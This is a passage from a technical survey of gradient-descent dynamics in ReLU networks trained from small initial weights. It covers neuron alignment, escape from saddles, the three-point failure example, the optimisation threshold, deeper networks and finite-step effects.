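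In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained 50 neurons on five points on a line, with starting weights of standard deviation 0.000005. The neurons that were active on some data first gathered into groups. The loss dropped sharply at about epoch 42,000, when two sets of tiny neurons could grow, and again at about epoch 152,000, when only one was left. After that, every neuron was either large or inactive on all the data, and the network stayed at a local minimum, which can be a poor solution. Some neurons had been attracted to a direction exactly perpendicular to one data point, and they stayed on the boundary between being active and inactive on that point.

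### Two neurons that align and then separate

Large aligned neurons can separate and lower the loss if the loss averages over infinitely many Gaussian inputs, because any turn then changes a neuron's response to some of them. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* analyses this for the target function

f*(x) = max(0, v₁·x) + max(0, v₂·x),

where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at an angle α of at most 90°. The network has two neurons, w₁ and w₂, with output weights that stay at 1. Training is gradient flow on the exact average square loss.

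**Turning.** Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles from w₁ to the two targets and γ the angle between the neurons, all in radians. The direction u₁ of the first neuron obeys

du₁/dt = (1/(2π‖w₁‖)) · [(π − θ₁)v₁ + (π − θ₂)v₂ − (π − γ)w₂]⊥,

where ⊥ means the part perpendicular to w₁. The equation for the second neuron has the same form. The factor 1/‖w₁‖ is why smaller neurons turn faster in this model, as noted earlier. The interaction term containing w₂ is negligible while w₂ is small. The other two terms always turn the neuron towards the bisector, the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂, unless it points exactly along the bisector or exactly away from it.

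**Growth.** Once both neurons point along the bisector, their norms r₁ and r₂ both grow at the rate

r_s − (r₁ + r₂)/2, where r_s = [(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]/π.

The average norm approaches r_s and the difference between the norms stays constant. From small weights of similar size, the network therefore approaches a saddle where both neurons equal r_s times the unit vector along the bisector. The paper proves this if the starting norms are within a fixed factor of each other, neither neuron starts too close to the direction opposite the bisector, and the initial scale is small enough. The time to come within a given distance of the saddle is bounded independently of the scale. The ln(1/λ) wait does not occur here because the output weights do not have to grow.

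**Separation.** Near the saddle, small differences between the neurons grow exponentially. The component of w₁ − w₂ along v₁ − v₂ grows at the rate

μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(π r_s),

and components perpendicular to both targets grow at half this rate. Let r be the average starting norm and b the starting length of the component along v₁ − v₂. The time T at which the neurons have moved a fixed small distance away from the bisector is

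T = (1/μ) ln(1/b) − ln(1/r), up to a bounded error.

The second term appears because the difference b already grows during the approach to the saddle. While the neurons' norms rise from r to about 1, b grows by a factor of about r^(−μ). Since μ is less than 1, the norms grow faster than b, so the angle between the neurons still shrinks.

| Angle between targets | Norm at the saddle, r_s | Separation rate, μ | Extra escape time when all starting weights are 10 times smaller |
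|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 60° | 0.88 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.17 | 11.2 |

The escape-time theorem again requires starting norms of similar size. In d dimensions, r√d must be small even after multiplication by logarithmic factors, and b must be at least of order r/√d. Both neurons must start on the bisector's side, and they must start on opposite sides with respect to v₁ − v₂. Independent random directions satisfy the two sign conditions only one time in eight. For Gaussian starting weights of standard deviation σ that meet all the conditions, the formula becomes

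T = (1/μ − 1) ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d, up to a bounded error.

In simulations with σ = 0.0001, T grew with ln d at fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from the escape to the final fit hardly depended on the dimension.

A separate theorem shows that the neurons eventually match the two targets from almost every starting point at any scale, but it gives no rate. If the neurons start on opposite sides with respect to v₁ − v₂, they stay on those sides, so the one that starts on the v₁ side ends at v₁. For example, if the targets are 90° apart and the neurons start with norm 0.0001, in the plane of the targets and 10° to either side of the bisector, they turn to within about half a degree of the bisector and then separate until each is 45° from it. The small difference in direction that remains at the saddle determines which target each neuron fits.

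### Starting angles and final norms

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studies how well a neuron's starting angle predicts its final size in a classifier with two outputs. The paper addresses the "lottery ticket" observation that a large network contains a small subnetwork that performs about as well as the whole when trained alone from its original starting weights. Pinson argues that the important neurons are those that start close to their target direction. They grow first and reduce the errors, which slows the growth of the rest.

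The argument uses a formula in which the product of a neuron's input and output norms grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ‖D‖ cos δ, where δ is the neuron's angle to D. The formula assumes that δ barely changes while the norms grow, but the example with neurons at 35° and 80° showed that this assumption holds only for a limited time. The formula therefore describes how fast a lead grows at a given moment, but overstates the final lead between neurons with the same D.

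Pinson tested the idea on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons and trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. With 200 images and very small starting weights, the loss stayed flat at first. At step 500, just before the loss fell, neurons with a larger cosine to their target direction had much larger norms, and the relationship looked exponential. The cosines at step 500 predicted very well which neurons would end up largest, and the cosines at step 0 already predicted this to a large degree. After training, Pinson merged the neurons that pointed in almost exactly the same direction, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss by 0.1%.

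With starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, the initial plateau disappeared and merging neurons worsened the fit. The early angles still correlated with the final norms with both 200 and 2,000 images, but the exponential pattern was weaker, especially with more images. The main evidence for all these predictions is scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much of the variation the angle explains.

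The exact solution for a constant D suggests that the starting angle should explain only part of the differences in final norm. A neuron's late-time contribution is proportional to (a(0) + p(0))², where p(0) is the component of its starting weights along D. In Pinson's network every weight has the same standard deviation, so a(0) and p(0) vary by the same amount, but the angle reflects only p(0). If all the neurons shared one D, the top tenth would supply about 44% of the total contribution and the bottom half only 7%. Random starting weights can therefore produce very unequal final norms even if no neuron has a lasting advantage in growth rate.

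Pinson gives two further reasons why early angles cannot predict everything. Groups of neurons with different active data grow at different speeds, so a measurement at one moment may miss a group that has not yet started to grow. The target directions also change once the loss falls, so a neuron that was badly aligned may become well aligned.

### Predicting each neuron's share

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* predicts how much each neuron contributes in the simpler setting described earlier, with Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Once every neuron points along the target vector or directly opposite to it, an exact fit determines the total contribution of each of these two groups but not each neuron's share of it. By the growth law given earlier, that share is proportional to (|a(0)| + p(0))², where p(0) is now measured towards the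 direction the neuron will take.

This share is set while the neurons align. Afterwards, neurons in a group point almost the same way, so they grow at the same proportional rate and their relative sizes stay nearly constant until the network fits the target. The proof must also show that this growth does not undo the alignment. Neurons within a group tend to stabilise one another's directions, and the two groups hardly interact because they respond to nearly opposite sets of inputs. If λ is chosen so that the initial output is of order λ², the theorem bounds the relative error of the predicted shares by a constant times √λ.

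For balanced neurons with equal starting norms, each neuron's share of its group's total is proportional to (1 + cos θ(0))², where θ(0) is the angle between its starting and final directions. In a group of two neurons with θ(0) of 72.5° and 101.5°, the shares should be 73% and 27%.

The experiments used 20-dimensional inputs and networks of 4, 16 and 64 neurons, with 20 runs at each width. Within each run, the neurons started with contributions of equal size and at angles between 60° and 120° from their final directions. In every run, the neurons aligned before the network fitted the target. The error for each neuron was the absolute logarithm of its observed share divided by its predicted share. The median error was at most 0.086 at every width, so a typical share was within about 9% of its prediction. The correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948.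 Assuming equal shares instead gave errors of about 0.18 to 0.30. With a step size ten times smaller and a fresh example at every step, the error for 16 neurons fell to 0.019 and the correlation rose to 0.997.

All of these neurons turned by roughly 60° or more from their starting directions, yet their starting angles still determined how much of the target each one fitted. The claim that small initial weights make neurons "forget" their initialisation therefore holds in this setting for the final directions but not for the sizes of the contributions.

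The prediction also worked outside the theorem's assumptions. When every neuron started between 127° and 154° from its final direction, all the runs still fitted the target, and the average error within a run was typically 0.19, compared with 0.60 for equal shares. With a tanh-shaped target, which the network cannot fit exactly, the median errors were between 0.04 and 0.07. The initial scale mattered more. Every run fitted the target at λ = 0.03 and below, but none did within 30,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and above.

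When some input directions vary more than others, the early driving vector no longer points along the target. In one test, the variance was ten times larger in one direction than in another, and the target lay halfway between the two. The neurons first turned towards a direction about 39° from the target and later rotated to the target. Predictions of the shares had a median error of 0.175 when based on the angle to the target, and 0.069 when based on the angle to the temporary direction. The shares therefore depended on the direction the neurons turned towards while they were small.

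Noisy labels changed the directions more than the shares. With noise a tenth the size of the signal, the network began to fit the noise after very long training. By step 200,000, the largest angle to the target direction had reached 0.43 radians (25°), while the typical share had changed by less than 3% since step 10,000. The alignment and the predicted shares both deteriorated substantially only when the noise was at least 0.3 times the size of the signal.

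## When neurons lose the directions they need

After early alignment, most neurons point in a few directions, and training can then lower the loss only by growing or turning those neurons. If fitting the data requires a neuron that points in another direction, training can stop at a positive loss.

The smallest case, in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, has one neuron and two data points with positive labels and a negative inner product. The neuron starts active on x₂ and just inactive on x₁. Each gradient step adds a positive multiple of x₂ to its weights, which pushes its response to x₁ further below zero, so it never fits x₁. A second neuron pointing towards x₁ would solve the problem. A very wide network can start with neurons pointing in every direction, and two well-known theorems rely on this coverage. Boursier and Flammarion's three-point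 example shows that when the initial weights are small, the network can lose this coverage during training.

### Why the proofs need neurons in every direction

A network is omnidirectional if its neurons cover every combination of a direction for w and a sign for a. Only an infinitely wide network can cover them all, but a wide finite network with random weights comes close. With two-dimensional inputs and 200,000 neurons, neighbouring neurons with the same sign of a start about 0.004° apart on average.

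To see why this helps, let G_t be the function G from the early phase, computed with the current errors instead of those at zero output. A balanced neuron pointing along u grows at the proportional rate G_t(u) if its output weight is positive, and at −G_t(u) if its output weight is negative. In any direction where G_t is nonzero, a tiny neuron whose output weight has the right sign would therefore grow and lower the loss. If G_t is zero in every direction, no added neuron can lower the loss, and the network is at a global minimum because the loss is convex in the network's output.

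Training an omnidirectional network cannot settle at a point where G_t(u) is nonzero for some u. The network has neurons near u with the right sign, and these would grow exponentially.

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) uses this idea to prove that if training converges in the limit of infinite width, it converges to a global minimum. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) makes the contradiction explicit by showing that a nonzero limit of G_t would make the average squared size of the weights grow exponentially, when it must grow more slowly than linearly in time.

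Both proofs also depend on the network staying omnidirectional while it trains. If a neuron's velocity varies smoothly with its weights, training stretches the whole sphere of directions like a rubber sheet. Neurons can crowd together in some places and thin out in others, but no gap opens in the directions they cover.

### Three points that a wide network does not fit

The running example has the points (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons with output weight 1 and input weights (0.95, 0.05) and (−0.95, 0.05) fit these labels exactly. Their input weights point at 3° and 177°.

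Boursier and Flammarion prove that a network starting from small weights does not reach this fit or any other. Their theorem covers a range of data around the example, which is on the edge of that range. For some η below 1/6, the outer points lie within η of (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in each coordinate and have labels between 1 and 1 + η. The middle point lies within η of (0, 1) and has a positive label of at most η. Random data fall in such a range with positive probability, so the example does not depend on a coincidence. The starting weights are chosen as in their alignment theorem.

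Training goes through three phases.

Every positive-weight neuron that starts active on at least one data point turns towards the only extremal vector, (0, 0.7). The slowest balanced neurons start just above −45°, where they are active only on x₃. If the output is still negligible, they become active on all three points by time 7.8. At λ = 0.001, the output is below 0.04 at that time. After that, no positive-weight neuron points near 3° or 177°. Each positive-weight neuron is active on either all the data or none of it, and the negative-weight neurons have shrunk.

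**Growth.** The aligned neurons now behave like one neuron. If they point exactly along the vertical, the network's output has the same value c at all three points, and the driving vector is (0, 0.7 − c). The output follows

dc/dt = 2c(0.7 − c)

and levels off at 0.7, the average label. This is the least-squares line for these data. In the general proof, the neurons first take a time of order ln(1/λ) to reach a small size that does not depend on λ. They then approach the least-squares line so quickly that the negative-weight neurons have no time to grow.

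Near the line, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, so the remaining distance shrinks exponentially and the weights converge.

In the example, the loss falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there. No single neuron can achieve a lower loss. For instance, a neuron that fits x₂ and x₃ exactly and is inactive on x₁ has a loss of 0.167.

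The function G_t shows why the network cannot leave. At the least-squares line, the errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, which gives these values:

| Angle of w | G_t at the least-squares line | Positive-weight neurons left there |
|---|---|---|
| −45° to 45° | positive, up to 0.1 at 0° | none |
| 45° to 135° | 0 | all the aligned ones |
| 135° to 225° | positive, up to 0.1 at 180° | none |
| 225° to 315° | 0 | the inactive ones |

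A tiny positive-weight neuron at 0° or 180° would grow and lower the loss, but none is left. G_t is never negative, so a negative-weight neuron can only shrink or stay the same size.

Starting with more neurons does not help, because the extra ones also turn to the vertical. The threshold on λ depends only on the data, as in the alignment theorem, so the result holds even with infinitely many neurons.

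### The published run

Boursier and Flammarion's experiment with 200,000 balanced neurons used data that the theorem does not cover. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alignment described earlier was complete by about iteration 3,000. By about iteration 6,500, the trained function was close to the least-squares line, while the negative-weight neurons were still tiny. When the run ended after 2 million iterations, the network was on that line and the weights were no longer moving.

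For these data the line is roughly 0.64 − 0.06x. Its loss is 0.088, compared with 0.31 for a network that outputs zero. The extremal vector points at 111° and the vector that represents the line points at 95°, so the neurons turned another 16° as a group while they grew. At the end, all 200,000 neurons were in two activation cones, one where neurons are active on every data point and one where they are active on none.

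Boursier and Flammarion list conditions under which the same proof extends the theorem beyond three points. All labels and all inner products between points must be positive, which leaves only one extremal vector. A single growing neuron must stay active on all the data. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight to the least-squares solution must only raise the loss. For three points on a line, this last condition means the least-squares line passes below both outer points.

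Whether the end point is a local minimum depends on the starting weights. It is one if every neuron starts with |a| > ‖w‖. If the neurons start balanced, some may shrink to exactly zero in the limit. The end point is then a saddle, because a suitable small change to the weights could let a zero neuron grow again in a useful direction. The published run used balanced neurons partly because finite gradient steps might have made such a change, but the network stayed on the line.

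### Which premise of the convergence theorems fails

The three-point network meets most of the conditions in Chizat and Bach's theorem. The loss is convex, the weights converge, and a very wide network starts out omnidirectional. But it does not meet the smoothness condition, which requires a neuron's output to be differentiable with respect to its weights, with a continuous derivative.

Chizat and Bach note that ordinary ReLU neurons violate this condition. Even when the data have a continuous density, the derivative jumps where the input weights are zero and the output weight is not. They therefore prove their ReLU result for a modified network, in which each input weight θ is replaced by θ|θ| and each neuron has a fixed sign. Their proof that this version is differentiable also requires the data to have a density, so it does not cover finite data sets.

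Their experiments used the ordinary ReLU, with normally distributed inputs and labels generated by a network of 4 neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. The inputs came from a continuous distribution, so these results do not conflict with the three-point example.

Wojtowytsch extended the theorem to ordinary ReLU networks, under two main restrictions. First, each neuron must start with |a| at most equal to the norm of its input weights, which keeps it away from the points where the derivative jumps. Boursier and Flammarion assume the reverse inequality, but a balanced start satisfies both. Second, when a neuron turns slightly, the share of the data on which it switches on or off must be at most proportional to the size of the turn. No finite data set satisfies this, because a neuron that crosses a data point's boundary switches on or off for the whole point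 at once.

In the three-point example, a gap in the neurons' directions opens at such a boundary. A positive-weight neuron at −44° is active on x₃ and turns more than 130° to the vertical, while one at −46° is active on no data point and never moves. If each data point were a small cloud of points instead, neurons near −45° would be active on only a thin sliver of the cloud and turn very slowly. Some would still be turning when the network reached the least-squares line, and they could then grow. This suggests that an infinitely wide network could eventually fit the clouds, but would take longer the smaller they are. A finite network may have no neurons close enough to −45° for this to happen.

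So the theorems are compatible, and the disagreement is about which idealisation describes practice. The convergence theorems are also weaker than they first appear, because Chizat and Bach assume that training converges. Wojtowytsch instead assumes that G_t approaches a single limit, which has not been proved in general. The full result also needs a technical regularity condition. Wojtowytsch verifies it for two-dimensional inputs, but it may fail in dimension eight and above.

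Alignment does not always destroy omnidirectionality. Boursier and Flammarion note that their alignment theorem allows a few neurons to remain in every direction while most gather in a few directions. Chizat and Bach's proof suggests that these few neurons may be enough, because a network passing close to a bad stationary point can escape if at least one neuron with the right sign lies where G_t is nonzero.

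### Changes that rescue the network, and one that does not

Neurons that start with |a| < ‖w‖ can change the sign of their output weights during alignment. Boursier and Flammarion state that having some of these neurons keeps the three-point network omnidirectional, so it reaches the global minimum. This may be because, by the delay formula given earlier, neurons with a(0) + p(0) close to zero take very long to turn one way or the other, and a wide network always has some of them.

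In an experiment by Boursier and Flammarion, a very wide network lost directions it needed to fit the data. They trained it on 40 points drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and labeled without noise by a fixed network of eight neurons. The trained network's input and output weights started as independent Gaussian draws, as is common practice. At about iteration 6,500, its neurons still pointed in all directions. By iteration 240,000, the network was equivalent to a single neuron, and some activation cones no longer contained any neurons. After 2 million iterations, it was equivalent to five neurons and missed two small bumps in the target because the cones needed to fit them were empty.

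Leaky ReLUs help with the three points because they have no inactive neurons. Some neurons that would be inactive with ordinary ReLUs turn arbitrarily slowly, which keeps every direction covered in an infinitely wide network. But if the threshold on λ may depend on the width, finite networks still fail, because each has a slowest neuron, which has time to turn when λ is small enough. Boursier and Flammarion expect that even infinitely wide leaky networks would fail on more intricate data. They leave open whether the same failure can occur in classification.

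### The optimisation threshold

In the three-point example, the network ends at a worse fit than it could reach. In their follow-up paper on simplicity bias, Boursier and Flammarion argue that the same mechanism can improve predictions on new data. They study labels of the form

y_k = β·x_k + noise.

Although a wide network could fit every label, including the noise, a network starting from small weights provably converges to a nearly linear function once the number of data points n exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, called the optimisation threshold. This holds with high probability for any width that isn't very small, and for λ up to order 1/d.

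The threshold comes from the driving vectors. The inputs x and −x are equally likely, so with infinitely many data points the driving vector at zero output is ½Σβ for every direction of w, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. With n data points, it differs from ½Σβ by at most order √(d² log n / n), uniformly over all directions. The theorem assumes that each input's distance from the plane perpendicular to β is at least a margin of order 1/√d times the input's length. Once the deviation is smaller than this margin, relative to the input's length, D·x_k has the same sign as β·x_k for every data point and every neuron. Solving √(d² log n / n) < 1/√d for n gives a threshold of order d³ log d.

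Beyond the threshold there are only two extremal vectors, one near ½Σβ and one near −½Σβ. Positive-weight neurons turn to the first and become active exactly on the points with β·x_k positive. Negative-weight neurons turn to the second and become active on the other points. Each group then grows until it reaches the least-squares fit on its half of the data. The trained function is

f(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x),

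where β₊ and β₋ are the two least-squares fits. With many data points both are close to β, so f is almost linear.

This solution has a positive training loss because it does not fit the noise. Its expected error on new data exceeds the noise level by only about d/n, which vanishes as n grows. A network that fits every noisy label in a fixed dimension has an extra error that does not vanish.

### Experiments on the threshold

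Boursier and Flammarion tested the prediction on networks with 10,000 neurons, using five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a noise variance of 0.09. They trained each network for 8 million steps of stochastic gradient descent. The experiments did not meet two of the theorem's assumptions, because Gaussian inputs can lie close to the plane perpendicular to β and the starting weights were drawn from an ordinary Gaussian.

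With small training sets, the networks fitted every label and did much worse on new data than least squares. Once the training set reached around 3,000 points, they began to finish training near the least-squares solution, even though a network of 10,000 neurons has 60,000 weights. The absolute cosine between a neuron's direction and the least-squares vector was above 0.9 for 31% of neurons with 500 points and for 91% with 5,000. The few neurons that did not align with this vector grew later and fitted a few data points, which slightly lowered the training loss and hardly changed the test loss.

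| Setting | Network stops fitting all the labels | Test loss close to the noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear target, d = 5 | about 2,000 points | about 3,000 points |
| Linear target, d = 10 | about 10,000 points | about 80,000 points |
| Target of five ReLU neurons, d = 5 | about 2,000 points | about 17,000 points |

Doubling the dimension multiplies d³ by 8, but the point at which the network stopped fitting everything rose about fivefold, and the point at which it matched least squares rose about 27-fold. Two values of d are too few to establish the exponent, but the second threshold seems to grow faster than the theorem predicts. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the extra neurons that grow outside the theorem's assumptions.

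Boursier and Flammarion also replaced the ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation function. Chizat and Bach's result implies that an infinitely wide GeLU network should fit all the data. But the network with 10,000 neurons already failed to do so at 500 points, and switching to the Adam optimizer changed little. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that GeLU makes it harder to fit noise because it is almost linear near zero, where training starts.

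Another explanation is that large gradient steps prevent the network from settling at a solution that fits the noise. Boursier and Flammarion tested this by continuing to train a network on 8,000 points while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. If large steps were the cause, the training loss should have fallen, but it stayed near 0.082, so they are probably not the cause here. The test cannot rule out a very slow escape, because the learning rates in the extra run add up to only about 4% of the total in the original run. Training from scratch with a learning rate of 0.001 also ended near the least-squares solution.

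### A simpler solution or a failure to fit

How many directions survive alignment depends on how the number of data points n compares with the dimension d. Orthogonal data, which need n ≤ d, have of order 2ⁿ extremal vectors, so neurons can settle in many directions. Dana and colleagues' result guarantees an exact fit for nearly orthogonal data at modest width. With many points in few dimensions, the extremal vectors cluster around a few directions set by the overall pattern of the labels. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that for typical structured data the number of extremal vectors stops growing with n, while an exact fit needs more and more neurons. In that case, the network cannot fit all the data points.

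Whether this is good depends on what the network leaves out. In the linear model it leaves out noise, and the prediction improves. In the 40-point experiment the labels had no noise, so the missing bumps were part of the target. For the three-point data, the output of 0.7 is sensible if the middle label of 0.1 is an error around a flat line. If the label reflects a real dip, the network has failed to learn it, and more width or training time will not help.

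Boursier and Flammarion emphasise that even the poor fits are simple. The three-point network ends at the best fit one neuron can give, and the 40-point network seems to end at the best fit with five. These are only two examples, and they do not show that the simpler function predicts new data better.

More data can also make missing directions less of a problem when the target comes from a small network. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, study ReLU networks that learn such a target from Gaussian inputs, using the exact average loss. They find that extra neurons make global minima easier to reach and convergence to bad local minima less common. Because this loss averages over infinitely many inputs, there is no noise in the sample to fit, and turning a neuron slightly changes its gradient only slightly. In the three-point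 example, by contrast, extra neurons made no difference.

Larger starting weights avoid the three-point failure but may bring back lazy training and so worsen predictions on some tasks. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice, although such scales are harder to analyse than either extreme. They also note that as the training set grows, image-generating diffusion models and transformers that learn tasks from examples in their input can stop fitting it exactly and then generalise better. They leave open whether early alignment, unstable minima or something else explains this.

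## Deeper networks and finite learning rates

The theorems so far mostly cover networks with two layers of weights, trained with infinitely small steps. Practical networks have more layers and train in finite steps on random batches of data. These differences affect how long a neuron keeps its starting direction.

### Depth and the wait near zero

In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, every path from input to output passes through one weight per layer, so multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^L. The gradient with respect to any one weight contains the other L − 1 factors, so it is of order λ^(L−1). Relative to its size λ, a weight therefore changes at a rate of order λ^(L−2). With two layers this rate does not depend on λ, which is why small neurons turn as fast as larger ones, but with three or more layers, neurons with smaller weights turn more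 slowly.

The earlier example with two perpendicular data points shows the difference. Add a layer, so that f(x) = a₂·max(0, a₁·max(0, w·x)), and start with a₁ = a₂ = ‖w‖. While the output is negligible, w moves at velocity a₁a₂D, and the part of w perpendicular to D stays fixed. The balance law keeps a₁ and a₂ equal to ‖w‖, so the neuron turns at the rate ‖D‖‖w‖ sin θ. Since ‖w‖ sin θ is the length of the fixed perpendicular part, the angle to D falls at a constant rate,

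‖D‖ · ‖w(0)‖ · sin θ(0).

Starting at 35° with a norm of 0.001, the neuron comes within 1° of D at time 1,463, compared with 5.1 in the two-layer network. If the norm starts at 0.000001 instead, reaching that point takes 1.46 million units of time.

The neuron still finishes turning while it is small, because its norm grows 33-fold during the turn at either depth. With D held constant, the norm would reach 1 at time 1,505, shortly after the turn. But both times are proportional to 1/λ, so shrinking λ no longer makes the turn a smaller fraction of the time the norm takes to reach 1.

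The time to leave zero depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* proves this for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, under gradient flow on the exact average loss. If r layers start at scale λ (ε in the paper) and the others at scale 1, the time is independent of λ for r = 1, of order ln(1/λ) for r = 2 and of order λ^(−(r−2)) for larger r. It is inversely proportional to the length of the average of yx over the data, which must not be zero. Labels such as |x| on symmetric inputs make this average zero.

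An output bias also changes the scaling, because it adds directly to the output and grows at a rate that does not shrink with λ. It can fit the average label while the weights are still tiny, so that afterward only the labels' deviations from that average drive the neurons.

### The function that replaces G

Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, replace the function G with one that takes all the weights at once. Let W be a single long vector containing every weight in the network. Their neural correlation function is

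N(W) = Σ e_k f(x_k; W),

with the errors e_k taken at zero output. For a two-layer ReLU network, N is n times the sum of a_j‖w_j‖G(u_j) over the neurons, where u_j is the direction of neuron j.

If the loss is summed over the data, gradient flow is steepest ascent on N while the output is negligible. The direction of W can settle only where the gradient of N is parallel to W or zero, because W does not turn there. These directions are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of N on the unit sphere, and they are the counterparts of extremal vectors for single neurons.

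The 2024 theorem covers any network whose output scales like λ², including a deep ReLU network in which only two layers are trained. If λ is small enough, W either aligns with a KKT point to any chosen accuracy or shrinks to a negligible fraction of its starting length, and the weights stay small throughout. In one experiment, 20 squared-ReLU neurons with starting weights of standard deviation 0.00001 trained for 50,000 steps on 50 points in the plane. The loss barely changed, but the neurons turned to their final directions.

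Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, prove the corresponding result for outputs that scale like λ^L with L above 2. The length of W stays below a constant times λ until a time of order 1/λ^(L−2), and by then W has aligned or nearly vanished. The proof divides the weights by λ and measures time in units of 1/λ^(L−2). For the square loss, the rescaled weights s follow

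ds/dt = Σ (y_k − λ^L f(x_k; s)) ∇f(x_k; s),

where ∇f is the gradient in the weights. The initial scale appears only in the term λ^L f, so the path approaches steepest ascent on N as λ goes to zero. The starting direction alone decides which KKT point the weights approach, or whether they shrink instead.

These theorems are about the direction of W, so they are weaker than results about the direction of every neuron. A neuron with a tiny share of the total length can point anywhere without changing the direction of W much.

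If the weights start exactly along a KKT point W*, their length r obeys dr/dt = L·N(W*)·r^(L−1). The solution grows exponentially for L = 2. For larger L, it stays near λ for a long time and then shoots up. The waiting times are ln(1/λ)/(2N) for L = 2 and 1/(L(L−2)N λ^(L−2)) for larger L. With N = 1 they are:

| Initial scale λ | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 33 | 1,250 |
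| 0.001 | 3.5 | 333 | 125,000 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 333,000 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the four-layer network with λ = 0.001 would need about 12.5 million steps just to leave zero.

### What deep ReLU networks do

The theorem for deep networks does not cover ReLU networks because it requires gradients without jumps. It applies to linear networks and to activation functions such as max(0, z)². For these squared units, L is the power of λ in the output and is larger than the number of layers.

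Kumar and Haupt tested it on a two-layer network of 20 squared-ReLU neurons, for which L = 3. The data were 100 points in 10 dimensions, labelled by a network of two neurons. After 50,360 steps from λ = 0.05, the loss had hardly changed and the direction of W was close to a KKT point. Only one of the 20 neurons still had noticeable weights.

Such a winner can emerge because a neuron's proportional growth rate now increases with its size. Suppose two aligned neurons follow dr/dt = r², with initial sizes λ and 0.9λ. The first diverges at time 1/λ, when the second has reached only 9λ. In a two-layer ReLU network with the same driving vector for both, the ratio of their sizes would have stayed at 0.9.

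For plain ReLUs, Kumar and Haupt searched for KKT points directly, by gradient ascent on N with random data. In all 30 trials, with two and with three layers, the hidden weight matrices had rank one to numerical precision, so all the first-layer neurons that had not vanished lay along a single line.

This does not hold for every data set. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the directions in which a deep ReLU network's weights leave zero fastest. In these directions, the ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ's weight matrix is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this is still one half at the sixteenth layer, so the bound is weak for the first few layers. The paper also constructs a simple data set for which the fastest direction has a first weight matrix of rank two and later matrices of rank one. The weight vectors of first-layer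 neurons can therefore need more than one line even in a deep network.

### After the weights leave zero

Kumar and Haupt (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* that, for small λ, a network leaves zero along almost the same path as one that started exactly along its KKT point. If that path ends at a saddle, which is the next plateau, the network comes close to the same saddle. The theorem requires N to be positive at the KKT point and the point to be a strict local maximum in a quantitative sense. It does not cover ReLUs.

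Their example is the function w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ with label 4 at (1, 0) and label 1 at (0, 1). Both weights start at λ/√2. The larger label makes w₁ grow faster, so the weights pass close to the saddle (2, 0) before they reach the minimum (2, 1). In the exact solution for λ = 0.001, w₁ reaches 71% of its final value at time 0.50, and w₂ reaches 71% of its final value at time 1.81.

Under further conditions, neurons whose weights are zero at the KKT point also remain negligible until the network reaches the saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* proves that near such a saddle, the tiny neurons again stay small while their directions converge, now driven by the remaining errors.

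### Steps that jump a boundary

In a two-layer network, a gradient step of size η moves a neuron's input weights by ηaD, where a is its output weight. For a balanced neuron, this is a fraction η‖D‖ of the input weights' length, whatever the initial scale. With η = 0.01 and ‖D‖ = 0.7, one step turns the neuron by at most 0.4°. Finite steps therefore change little in the early phase when both layers are small. They matter much more when the output weight is large compared with the input weights.

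Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analyse a case of this kind. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 have labels 1, −1 and 1, and the network is

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g.

Its two neurons share w and b, and their output weights stay at 1. The loss is the logistic loss summed over the three points.

Every perfect classifier lies in the region |w| > |b|, which Nguyen and colleagues call the active cone. There, each outer point activates exactly one neuron. The middle point activates both neurons if b is positive and neither if it is not, so the region contains two activation cones in the sense used so far. If b ≤ −|w|, both neurons are inactive on all the data and never recover, so the loss cannot fall below ln(27/4), about 1.91.

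In the active cone |w| never decreases, and b decreases only while it is positive. Gradient flow therefore cannot carry b below −|w|, but a finite step can. For example, if w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = 2, a step with learning rate 0.25 gives w = 0.25 and b = −0.30. Both neurons are then dead because b is below −|w|. A step with learning rate 0.1 gives w = 0.22 and b = −0.06, which stays in the active cone.

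Nguyen and colleagues prove that a step stays in the cone if either of these conditions holds:

- η ≤ |w|/2
- η ≤ 1 and 2g < |w| + b

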